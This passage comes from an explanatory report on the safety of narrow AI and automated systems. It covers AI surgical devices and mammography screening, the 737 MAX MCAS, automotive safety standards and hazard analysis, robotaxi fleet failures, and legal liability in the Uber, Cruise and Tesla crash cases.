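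Injury reports are even harder to interpret. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries. The FDA has since received at least 100, involving injuries to at least 10 people. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

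The reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. Wider use could explain some of the increase, but nobody has published the number of operations before and after the change. The FDA also warns that several reports may describe the same incident and that reports cannot establish blame. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so it is hard to isolate the device's role from other things the two cases had in common. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence that it or its AI caused any injury. The lawsuits were still in progress in February 2026.

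The reports are a good reason to investigate but don't show that the AI caused the injuries. Investigators would need to compare the instrument position shown on the surgeon's screen with the true position in each case, much as the NTSB compared the Uber car's labels with the woman's actual path.

Raw reports can also exaggerate a problem. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. However, the company was reviewing its own product, and it declined to explain each incident fully.

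### A randomized trial of breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of this work. The software sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and helped them detect cancers. At least one radiologist still read every scan.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. The key measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. These include cancers that screening missed.

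| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that test. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. But the confidence interval includes no change, so the trial showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

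Screening with AI caught significantly more cancers, 29% more in an earlier analysis, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Based on the rates in the table, screening caught roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, a difference of about 80. There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save some lives, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. It will take much longer to find out whether fewer women die.

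Even so, this evidence is much better than what exists for most narrow systems. The researchers tested the software together with the radiologists who used it, and the control group supplied a fair human benchmark, whereas robotaxi researchers have to build one from police records and mileage estimates. Interval cancers are also discovered whether or not the radiologist suspected anything, while the usual definitions of sepsis count only patients whose doctors ordered tests or treatment.

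The result applies to a system that left radiologists in charge, so it gives little support for letting software clear mammograms alone, which would be closer to removing the driver from a car.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show that a narrow automated system can kill people without using AI. Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s by automatically pushing the nose down when it pointed too high. MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data.

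Angle-of-attack sensors measure the angle between an aircraft's wings and the oncoming air. Every 737 MAX has two, but MCAS used only one, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. It did this repeatedly while the false reading persisted, so the pilots had to keep pulling the aircraft out of dives.

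On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. According to the Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics had installed a faulty sensor. The crew of that flight made an incomplete entry in the defect record, and nobody fixed the fault. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar malfunction, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

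The pilots were the backup, but they lacked basic information. The flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS, according to the Indonesian report quoted in The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the House committee's findings. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. Boeing did not disclose that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Uber made a similar mistake in Tempe, where the car did not alert its operator when the one-second pause began.

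The Indonesian investigators also blamed the reliance on one sensor. Their agreement matters because the committee's Democratic majority wrote its report, and a reader might suspect politics in its criticism of Boeing and the regulator. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, including errors by maintenance staff and pilots. Those errors do not excuse the design, because an airline with thousands of flights will eventually have a bad sensor and a confused crew on the same day.

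Comparing the two sensors would have removed most of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000, and that 5% of these faults affect both sensors. A system that uses one sensor will misfire on one flight in 100,000, while a system that acts only when both sensors agree will misfire on about one in 2 million. When the sensors disagree, the second system can't determine which is wrong, but it can switch itself off and leave the flying to the pilots.

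Like the cars in Tempe and San Francisco, the aircraft had the information it needed, in this case from its second sensor. Relying on one input and expecting too much of the human backup are old engineering mistakes, and a review of only the machine-learning parts of a robotaxi would miss them. Training on data adds other mistakes, such as predicting sepsis from a doctor's decision to treat it. No engineer would deliberately write that rule, but training will produce it because it fits the records so well.

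### Checks before and after a system goes into use

| | Testing before use | How faults come to light | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US robotaxis | Mostly by the company | Crash reports, company data, videos, complaints | The company, state and federal regulators |
| Hospital prediction models | Often none by the hospital itself | Studies that compare scores with outcomes | Each hospital |
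| AI-enabled medical devices | Usually no trial on patients | Recalls and unconfirmed reports to the FDA | The maker, the FDA or a hospital |
| Airliners | Government certification | Official accident investigations | Aviation authorities |

Hospitals can test a prediction model silently, without showing its scores to staff. Both Massachusetts hospital groups ran the sepsis model this way for months, so its mistakes could not affect any patient. A car company can also run new software in the background while a human drives, but the company won't learn how other drivers would have reacted to the software's choices.

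Certification by a government agency is formally stricter, but it did not stop MCAS. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* describes how Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the agency's behalf. At the FDA, the main group for assessing AI in medical devices lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025, according to the Reuters investigation.

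Aviation is much better at investigating disasters than medicine is at noticing them. An airliner crash is impossible to overlook, but a missed sepsis alert can go unnoticed. Roughly one in ten patients with sepsis died in hospital in the four-system study, so a few additional deaths from missed alerts would not stand out. Researchers needed access to thousands of records to find the weakness at Michigan. Robotaxis fall in between, since their crashes are visible but many of their traffic violations are not.

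Even conspicuous failures do not always lead to a quick stop. Authorities grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet only after a second crash, more than four months after the Lion Air crash, and then kept it grounded for well over a year. A hospital can switch off a sepsis model in an afternoon because its doctors and nurses still know how to recognize sepsis without it. That could change as people come to depend on the software. If Swedish clinics use the 44% saving in reading time to employ fewer radiologists, they will find it much harder to turn the AI off when something goes wrong.

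## Safety engineering: preventing and containing failures

Engineers have to decide beforehand what a robotaxi will do if it develops a fault at 40 mph, because nobody can simply switch it off, as a hospital can with a sepsis model. Safety engineering means finding possible failures early, making them rarer and limiting the harm when they happen. Industry standards set out much of this practice, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

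### What each standard covers

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each dangerous situation on three scales. Severity (1 to 3) is how bad the injuries could be, exposure (1 to 4) is how often the car is in conditions where they could happen, and controllability (1 to 3) is how hard it would be for a driver to prevent them. The sum determines how rigorous the engineering must be. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

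Removing the driver can raise the level assigned to a fault. Suppose a fault makes a car pull gently to one side when it brakes. It could kill someone (3) and could happen on almost any trip (4), but a driver can correct it easily (1), so the total is 8 and the level is B. In a robotaxi nobody is there to correct it, so controllability becomes 3, the total rises to 10, and the level becomes D. Engineers can write software to correct the pull, but that software generally has to meet level D itself.

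This analysis is of little help with a crash like the one in Tempe, where no sensor had failed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, either from gaps in the specification or from components that perform too poorly for the situation. Uber's car had both problems, because its specification ignored jaywalking and its classifier was unsteady. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, then improve the design or restrict its use. The standard also covers remote assistance and back-office messages that can affect a vehicle's decisions, so it applied to the kind of overload that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco in 2025.

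ISO then adapted both standards to AI, mainly machine learning, in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It covers a learned component from the choice of training data through testing to retraining and reapproval after release. According to the standard, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for it to specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptable, so it leaves each project to build its own argument. It also omits the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which driverless cars rely on.

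Engineers call such an argument a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. For example, a company claiming that its cars cross intersections safely when the traffic lights are dark might argue that they recognize a dark signal, treat it as a four-way stop, and park if they cannot tell whose turn it is. The company would need test results or road data for each step, and a reviewer could see at once if any step lacked evidence.

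UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, is a standard that sets out what a safety case should contain for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It does not prescribe a particular technology, but it lists topics for developers to consider. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The safety case can cover infrastructure and support services as well as the vehicle, so a robotaxi company could include its remote staff and emergency phone line. Assessment is the weak point, because a company can assess its own case as well as bring in an independent assessor.

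The standards are meant to work together. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, and that the newer UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 fill the gap. ISO/TS 5083, titled *Road vehicles* (2025), gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4.

| Standard | Subject | Edition in late 2026 |
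|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Second (2018); third in preparation |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | First (2022); second in preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | First (2024); due for revision |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems as a whole | 2025 |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | Third (2023) |

Safety standards are revised slowly, while Waymo changes its software every few weeks. In January 2024, UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted the third edition for some time in 2027. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the training company Omnex, now forecasts it for the second quarter of 2028. The new edition of ISO 21448 was still a working draft in July 2026.

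### Finding hazards when every part works

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars once halted the ferry system in coastal Washington State. A rental company had fitted anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as a car on a ferry does. The devices worked as their designers intended, but they disabled the cars during the crossing, and the cars had to stay aboard until enough tow trucks arrived.

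Older methods of hazard analysis focus on broken parts. In a fault tree, engineers start from an accident, work back through the failures that could cause it, and combine their probabilities. This works well for valves and relays, whose failure rates engineers can measure, but poorly for software. A program that mishandles a situation will mishandle it every time, so the probability of failure depends on how often the situation comes up.

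Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment with 27 missile programs, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to deal with this. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who or what controls what, including software, staff and managers. Next they examine how each control action could be dangerous, and finally they work out what could cause that.

*Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways for a control action to be unsafe, and the earlier crashes supply an example of each:

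| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something takes the action when it is dangerous | Cruise's car pulled over with a woman underneath |
| The action is missing | Uber's system did not alert the operator when its one-second pause began |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Uber's car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Waymo's car stopped for a police officer, then drove off |

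Classifying crashes after they happen is much easier than predicting them. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied STPA in advance to a fully automated vehicle and found 27 unsafe control actions. Analysts reverse each one to get a safety constraint. One constraint was that, on a highway, the driving software must always provide a valid path to the motion controls. This is uncontroversial, but engineers still have to define "valid", which is most of the difficulty.

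Remote staff belong in the diagram too. A 2024 German analysis of a Level 4 vehicle, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, found that remote operation is an important source of unsafe control actions, but left human control errors out of its worked example to concentrate on the vehicle's surroundings. A company that left out those errors would have missed the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

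Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. Leveson invented the method, and researchers presented some of these comparisons at workshops for its users, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Somebody must also decide which causes to fix before a longer list can prevent any failures.

### One hazard from start to finish

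The invented fleet from the earlier blackout example has 1,000 cars and 20 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds per answer. The company wants to prepare for a city-wide power cut.

The losses to prevent are injuries, and delays to ambulances and fire engines. The hazard is that robotaxis block a street that an emergency crew needs. Describing the hazard as "slow answers from remote staff" would draw attention away from other possible causes, such as flat batteries, a closed depot or a dead mobile network. A power cut can cause all of them.

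The analysts then go through the control actions. For an assistant's permission to cross a dark intersection, they might find these problems:

| Permission to cross | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Given when it is dangerous | The assistant overlooks a cyclist at the edge of the camera image |
| Not given | The network is down and the car waits in the road |
| Too late or out of order | The last car in a line gets its answer before the first |
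| In force for too long | A police officer starts directing traffic after the assistant has answered |

**Requirement.** Three rules would cover much of this. A car must never wait for an answer inside an intersection. After one minute without an answer, it must leave the traffic lane and park. And the average wait must stay below a minute. The earlier formula for waiting time, rearranged, gives the largest fleet that meets the last rule:

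*N* = *c* × (*W* + *s* + *d*) / *s*

With 20 assistants (*c*), a one-minute wait (*W*), half a minute per answer (*s*) and 6 minutes of driving between requests (*d*), *N* is 300. The company therefore has to take 700 cars off the road or make the cars ask less often. To keep all 1,000 in service, each car would have to drive 23.5 minutes between requests.

**Test.** Engineers can simulate the power cut with the whole fleet, since a test of one car would never produce a queue. If the fleet meets the requirement in all 300 varied simulations, it would probably fail in fewer than 1% of power cuts like those simulated, by the same 3/*n* rule that applied to deaths. The company should also hold drills with real staff, including one with the mobile network switched off.

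**Monitoring.** On a normal day the assistants receive about 17 requests a minute. Suppose an alarm goes off when at least 30 arrive in each of two consecutive minutes. If requests come at random and at a steady rate, this will cause about two false alarms a year, though a real company would need to allow for busy hours. In a sudden city-wide power cut, the alarm would go off after two minutes, when about 210 cars would already be waiting. That is too slow for the alarm to be the main defense, so the cars have to park without human instructions.

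Under the stopping rule, once the alarm goes off, the shift supervisor stops all new trips in the area without asking an executive. Empty cars park in the nearest legal space. Service resumes only when the power has been back for an hour and the queue is empty. Writing the rule down in advance matters because a supervisor in the middle of a power cut will be tempted to wait. Waymo suspended its rides almost an hour after requests surged. A fixed rule avoids that delay, but it will sometimes close the service for an outage that would have ended in ten minutes.

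### Containing the failures that get through

According to Philip Koopman in Fortune (2025), driverless cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they cannot determine how to proceed. That works for a single car, but companies need other measures for broken cars, bad updates and failures that affect many cars at once.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent backup system | A broken or mistaken main system | Extra hardware and some needless braking |
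| Stopping off the road | Blocked lanes and rear-end collisions | The car drives on for a while with a fault |
| Working without a network | A lost connection or cloud outage | No help and no new orders in the meantime |
| Reserve remote staff | A surge in requests | Wages for people who mostly wait |
| Staged updates | A fault in new software | Safety repairs also arrive later |
| Rollback to older software | A fault in new software | The company loses the release's improvements |
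| Narrower operating domain | A known weakness | Lost trips |
| Access for police and firefighters | A stranded car in the way | Training and the risk of misuse |

A backup helps only if the fault that disables the main system doesn't also disable the backup. A second computer with its own power supply can stop the car when the first one fails, but if both run the same program, they will probably make the same mistake at the same time.

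Whether a faulty car should stop in its lane or drive to the shoulder depends on which is more likely to cause a collision. Suppose it stops in a lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour and a recovery crew takes 20 minutes to arrive. About 500 drivers then have to notice the car and avoid it. If one in 10,000 fails to, the chance of a collision is about 5%. Driving to the shoulder is better unless the car has more than a 5% chance of hitting something on the way. A car that has only lost its connection should reach the shoulder easily, but one whose sensors have failed may not.

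Stopping in lane requires the least from a damaged vehicle, and standards bodies addressed it early. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites an ISO standard on minimal risk maneuvers whose first part covers straight stops and in-lane stops. The paper's main subject is a sensible link between two measures in the table: where a company may rely on remote operation should depend on what the vehicle can do if it loses contact with the remote operator.

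A car that loses its network connection cannot receive an order to pull over, so engineers have to program it to respond to the loss itself. It might finish a short trip if its onboard software's confidence level is high enough, and otherwise park. Engineers also have to plan for a whole fleet losing contact at once. If 1,000 cars all drive to the nearest curb, many will head for the same spaces and block the street while they look. Giving each car a slightly different delay and a different set of parking places would help.

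Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told reporters after the San Francisco blackout that the federal government needs to make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, according to the Cyprus Mail. This would be expensive because it requires many more staff. In the hypothetical blackout, eliminating the wait for remote help took about 77 assistants, 57 more than the company had. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about four full-time workers, so 57 more posts would require roughly 240 extra employees. The company could keep a smaller reserve if its cars requested help less often.

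Staged updates limit the damage from new software by giving it to a few cars first. This catches common faults quickly but usually misses rare ones. The school districts in Austin and Atlanta together reported about two school-bus violations a week. If only 5% of the cars had received the faulty release, the expected number would have been 0.1 a week, and Waymo would have needed 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. No company will wait that long between releases, so before each one engineers have to search the logs and simulations for rare situations, such as a stopped school bus, where a small road trial is unlikely to reveal a fault.

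Waymo said a single software release introduced the school-bus fault, so rolling back that release would have fixed it. No earlier version handled construction zones safely, so Waymo instead narrowed the operating domain by taking its cars off freeways.

Firefighters cannot wait when a car is blocking a burning building. By December 2025 Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and it promised to update the training after the blackout. But training does little for a dispatcher who is on hold for 53 minutes. A better design would let a firefighter at the scene move the car without calling anyone. The company would then have to stop thieves and pranksters from using the same method. A code that only emergency services have might help, but codes shared with tens of thousands of people do not stay secret for long.

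### Why learned components are hard to verify

Engineers verify ordinary software by comparing it with a specification. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers train a network on examples instead. The examples become part of the specification, and a gap in them is as serious as a missing line of code but much harder to notice.

Standards for conventional software also assume that engineers can divide a program into units and test each one. One annex of ISO's AI specification covers where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning, and another covers what could count as a software unit inside a neural network. That question is hardest to answer for end-to-end designs, where testers may be unable to check whether the car detected a cyclist and have to judge from how it drove. Waymo's model represents objects explicitly, so testers can at least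 compare those objects with the real scene.

Average test scores can also mislead, because they don't show whether a detector's mistakes are spread out or clustered. A detector that processes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in one image out of 1,000 makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average. A single miss is harmless if the next image is correct, and if the mistakes were independent, ten misses in a row would practically never happen. But somebody crouching beside a wheelchair looks almost the same from one image to the next, so the detector may miss that person for several seconds.

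Retraining also makes testing harder because it can alter every weight in the network, whereas changing one hand-written rule leaves the rest of the code as it was. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests after each retraining, even those that seem unrelated to the change.

When engineers cannot fully verify a component, they can add a runtime monitor, a separate and usually simpler program that checks the component while the car is driving. The monitor might test whether the camera images resemble the training data, or whether the planned path runs through an object the lidar has detected. If a check fails, the monitor makes the car slow down or use a fallback path.

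Like sepsis alarms, monitors that check for rare errors can raise many false alarms even if they are seldom wrong. A planner that generates ten paths a second generates 36,000 an hour. A monitor that wrongly rejects one path in a million would then interrupt each car about once every 28 hours of driving. Across 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day, that is about 1,100 needless interventions daily. Engineers can loosen the check, but then it misses more real errors.

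A more basic limit is that a monitor enforces only the rules its designers gave it. A closed freeway lane is often empty, so a path through it can pass an obstacle check, as can a path through an intersection where a police officer has told the car to wait. Collision monitors would have done little to prevent most of Waymo's 2026 recalls.

In July 2026, Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and later drift in a network's behavior, among the gaps that the ISO 26262 committees need to close. It also listed runtime assurance and ways to measure whether millions of test scenarios provide enough coverage.

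Waymo uses AI to test and improve its driving model, according to its 2025 account of "demonstrably safe AI". One model drives, another generates simulated traffic, and a third, the critic, detects poor driving so that engineers can train the driving model on better alternatives. This system can find far more problems than people could by watching recordings. However, all three models build on the same foundation model, so the critic may miss the situations that the driving model handles badly, much as the separately written missile programs failed on the same hard cases. A critic from another company, trained on other data, would be a stricter test.

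### Can a good crash record replace a safety case?

Waymo published an outline of its safety case in 2023. The goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase also used in ISO standards. The outline sorts hazards into three layers: the hardware and software architecture, the car's behavior on the road, and the operation of the service, including remote assistance. Waymo collects evidence on each layer before a release and keeps checking it afterward. The layers are well chosen, since the blackout was mainly a failure in the operation of the service and would barely have shown up in an analysis of the other two layers.

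Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, objects to treating a low average crash rate as proof of safety. The average describes past software in past conditions and can hide a serious danger to a few people. After the blackout, he said regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", according to the Cyprus Mail. Crash rates can't provide that proof because no robotaxi fleet has yet been through a major earthquake.

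Waymo ended its account of the blackout by citing more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety. It does not offer this record as a replacement for a safety case, but it is right to cite it as evidence. Independent researchers at IIHS could recalculate Waymo's crash rate, while outsiders cannot check a safety case that a company keeps mostly confidential. People who write a safety case for their own product also tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review later found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

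Waymo's crash record is better evidence of safety in ordinary city driving than any argument its engineers could write. But Koopman is right that the record is weak evidence of how the cars will perform in an earthquake, in a new city or with next month's software, and that a company needs reasons to expect them to cope. Those reasons are much more credible if somebody outside the company has tried to refute them.

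### How much harm these methods prevent

Hardly anyone has measured the effect of hazard analysis. Comparing companies cannot isolate it, because a company that does thorough hazard analysis probably also has more money and better engineers. Waymo has a published framework and a low injury rate, but the framework may not be the cause of the low rate. The same framework was in place when Waymo's cars drove on public roads with the school-bus fault.

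The evidence is better for single measures. Automatic emergency braking is in effect an independent backup for a human driver, and it has cut rear-end crashes by half. The changes Uber made after the Tempe crash prevented the same crash in simulation. The evidence for reserve staff, the ability to park without a network connection, and access for firefighters comes mostly from arithmetic and from what went wrong without them. The evidence for STPA is the number of hazards that analysts find with it.

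Companies could produce better evidence with little extra work by giving an outside body their list of hazards before entering a new city. That body could later check how many serious incidents had been on the list. If the Highway Patrol's rolling roadblock was missing from Waymo's list, the analysis was too narrow. If it was there and the car tried to pass anyway, the analysts had done their job, and somebody had either accepted the risk or tested the remedy badly.

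## Who is held responsible after harm

After three crashes in which cars that were steering themselves killed or injured people, courts and regulators held different parties responsible. A court convicted the person behind the wheel in Uber's crash in Tempe. After a Cruise car with nobody behind the wheel crashed in San Francisco, the authorities fined the company for leaving information out of its reports. After a Tesla crash killed a woman in Florida, a jury divided the blame between the driver and the manufacturer.

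### Tempe: a conviction for the operator

The prosecutors responsible for Tempe had worked with Uber before, so they asked another Arizona county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney replied in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

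Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the television show played on another. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that the operator had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

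Uber settled with the victim's family (Fortune, 2019), so no civil jury decided whether its software was defective or its supervision careless. Polk's decision is hard to judge without her reasons. One likely obstacle to prosecution is that many people at Uber had each contributed to the dangerous arrangement. An operator who looks away from the road is much easier to prosecute than engineers and managers who each made only some of the decisions.

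### Cruise: fines for an incomplete account

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account of the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two crash reports that left out the dragging |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false record in a federal investigation |

Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. The commission questioned how the company had arrived at that figure, and Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise eventually paid the maximum of $7,500 per day.

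The federal penalties also concerned Cruise's crash reports. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the reports Cruise filed one day and nine days after the crash did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. The first report to mention it came on November 3, a month after the crash. But NHTSA had a video of the dragging from the first day. Prosecutors say in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) that Cruise employees tried to show the video on a call, but technical problems stopped the dragging from playing, and they sent a copy later that day. Cruise admitted submitting a false report in an agreement that suspends the prosecution for three years, provided it keeps to the terms.

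The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to an unnamed source in Fortune (2024). None of the fines was for the dragging itself. A missing sentence in a report is easy to prove, whereas a fine for the driving would have required proof that the software broke a particular rule when it pulled over. Regulators do need to punish concealment, because they depend on companies for most of their information. But if they fine only concealment, a company that promptly and fully reports a terrible driving error pays no fine at all. (The loss of its permits cost Cruise far more than these penalties did.)

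NHTSA's order also required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code and its known traffic violations, including those that led to no citation. Waymo's recall filings do not include such figures. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business less than three months later, so the order cannot have produced much useful data.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon,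 who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the collision and displayed an alert that gave no cause. The car was then about 46 meters from the Tahoe at 62 mph and would have needed about 55 meters to stop, even with hard braking and no reaction time. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

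McGee's testimony helped Tesla. He had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at the speed he was driving, and he said he knew it was his job to react to stop signs. But he said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla's records helped the plaintiffs. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. In response, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on this road.

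Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and misrepresentation claims before the trial, according to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defense side. That left claims about the design and the warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes one theory of defective design, that drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it could not handle. The manual's warnings seemed clear, but Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs considered them too hard to reach. Bloom called the name Autopilot "potentially confusing", according to CarComplaints' article *Benavides v. Tesla*.

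In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million for the estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two figures are apparently Tesla's share of larger sums, because Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports that the jury awarded the victim's parents $59 million, and 33% of that is $19.5 million. By the same calculation, the jury put Angulo's losses at about $70 million and the total harm at about $129 million.

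McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Fortune (2025). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. That was more than Tesla's share of the compensation but only a quarter of the final award.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It was still asking the court to throw out the verdict on November 9, 2026, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Some possible results are:

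| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6 million |
| The court cuts punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | About $170 million |
| The court removes punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| The court rules for Tesla | Nothing |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Whether the punitive award exceeds that limit depends on what counts as compensation, because the award is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but only about one and a half times the total.

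Business groups also support Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects to three features that the plaintiffs say the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief argues that Florida law holds a 2019 car to 2019 standards, when these features were not customary, and that the extra braking would have caused false alarms.

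This argument is weakest when applied to the block, which would only have enforced a limit in Tesla's own manual. General Motors had also sold Super Cruise since 2017, which monitored drivers with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla's supporters have a better case on causation. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that a block would not have stopped him from accelerating. But the plaintiffs argue that Autopilot had misled him about how safe the car was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The month-long driving studies suggest that such systems encourage inattention, but they cannot show what McGee would have done in another car.

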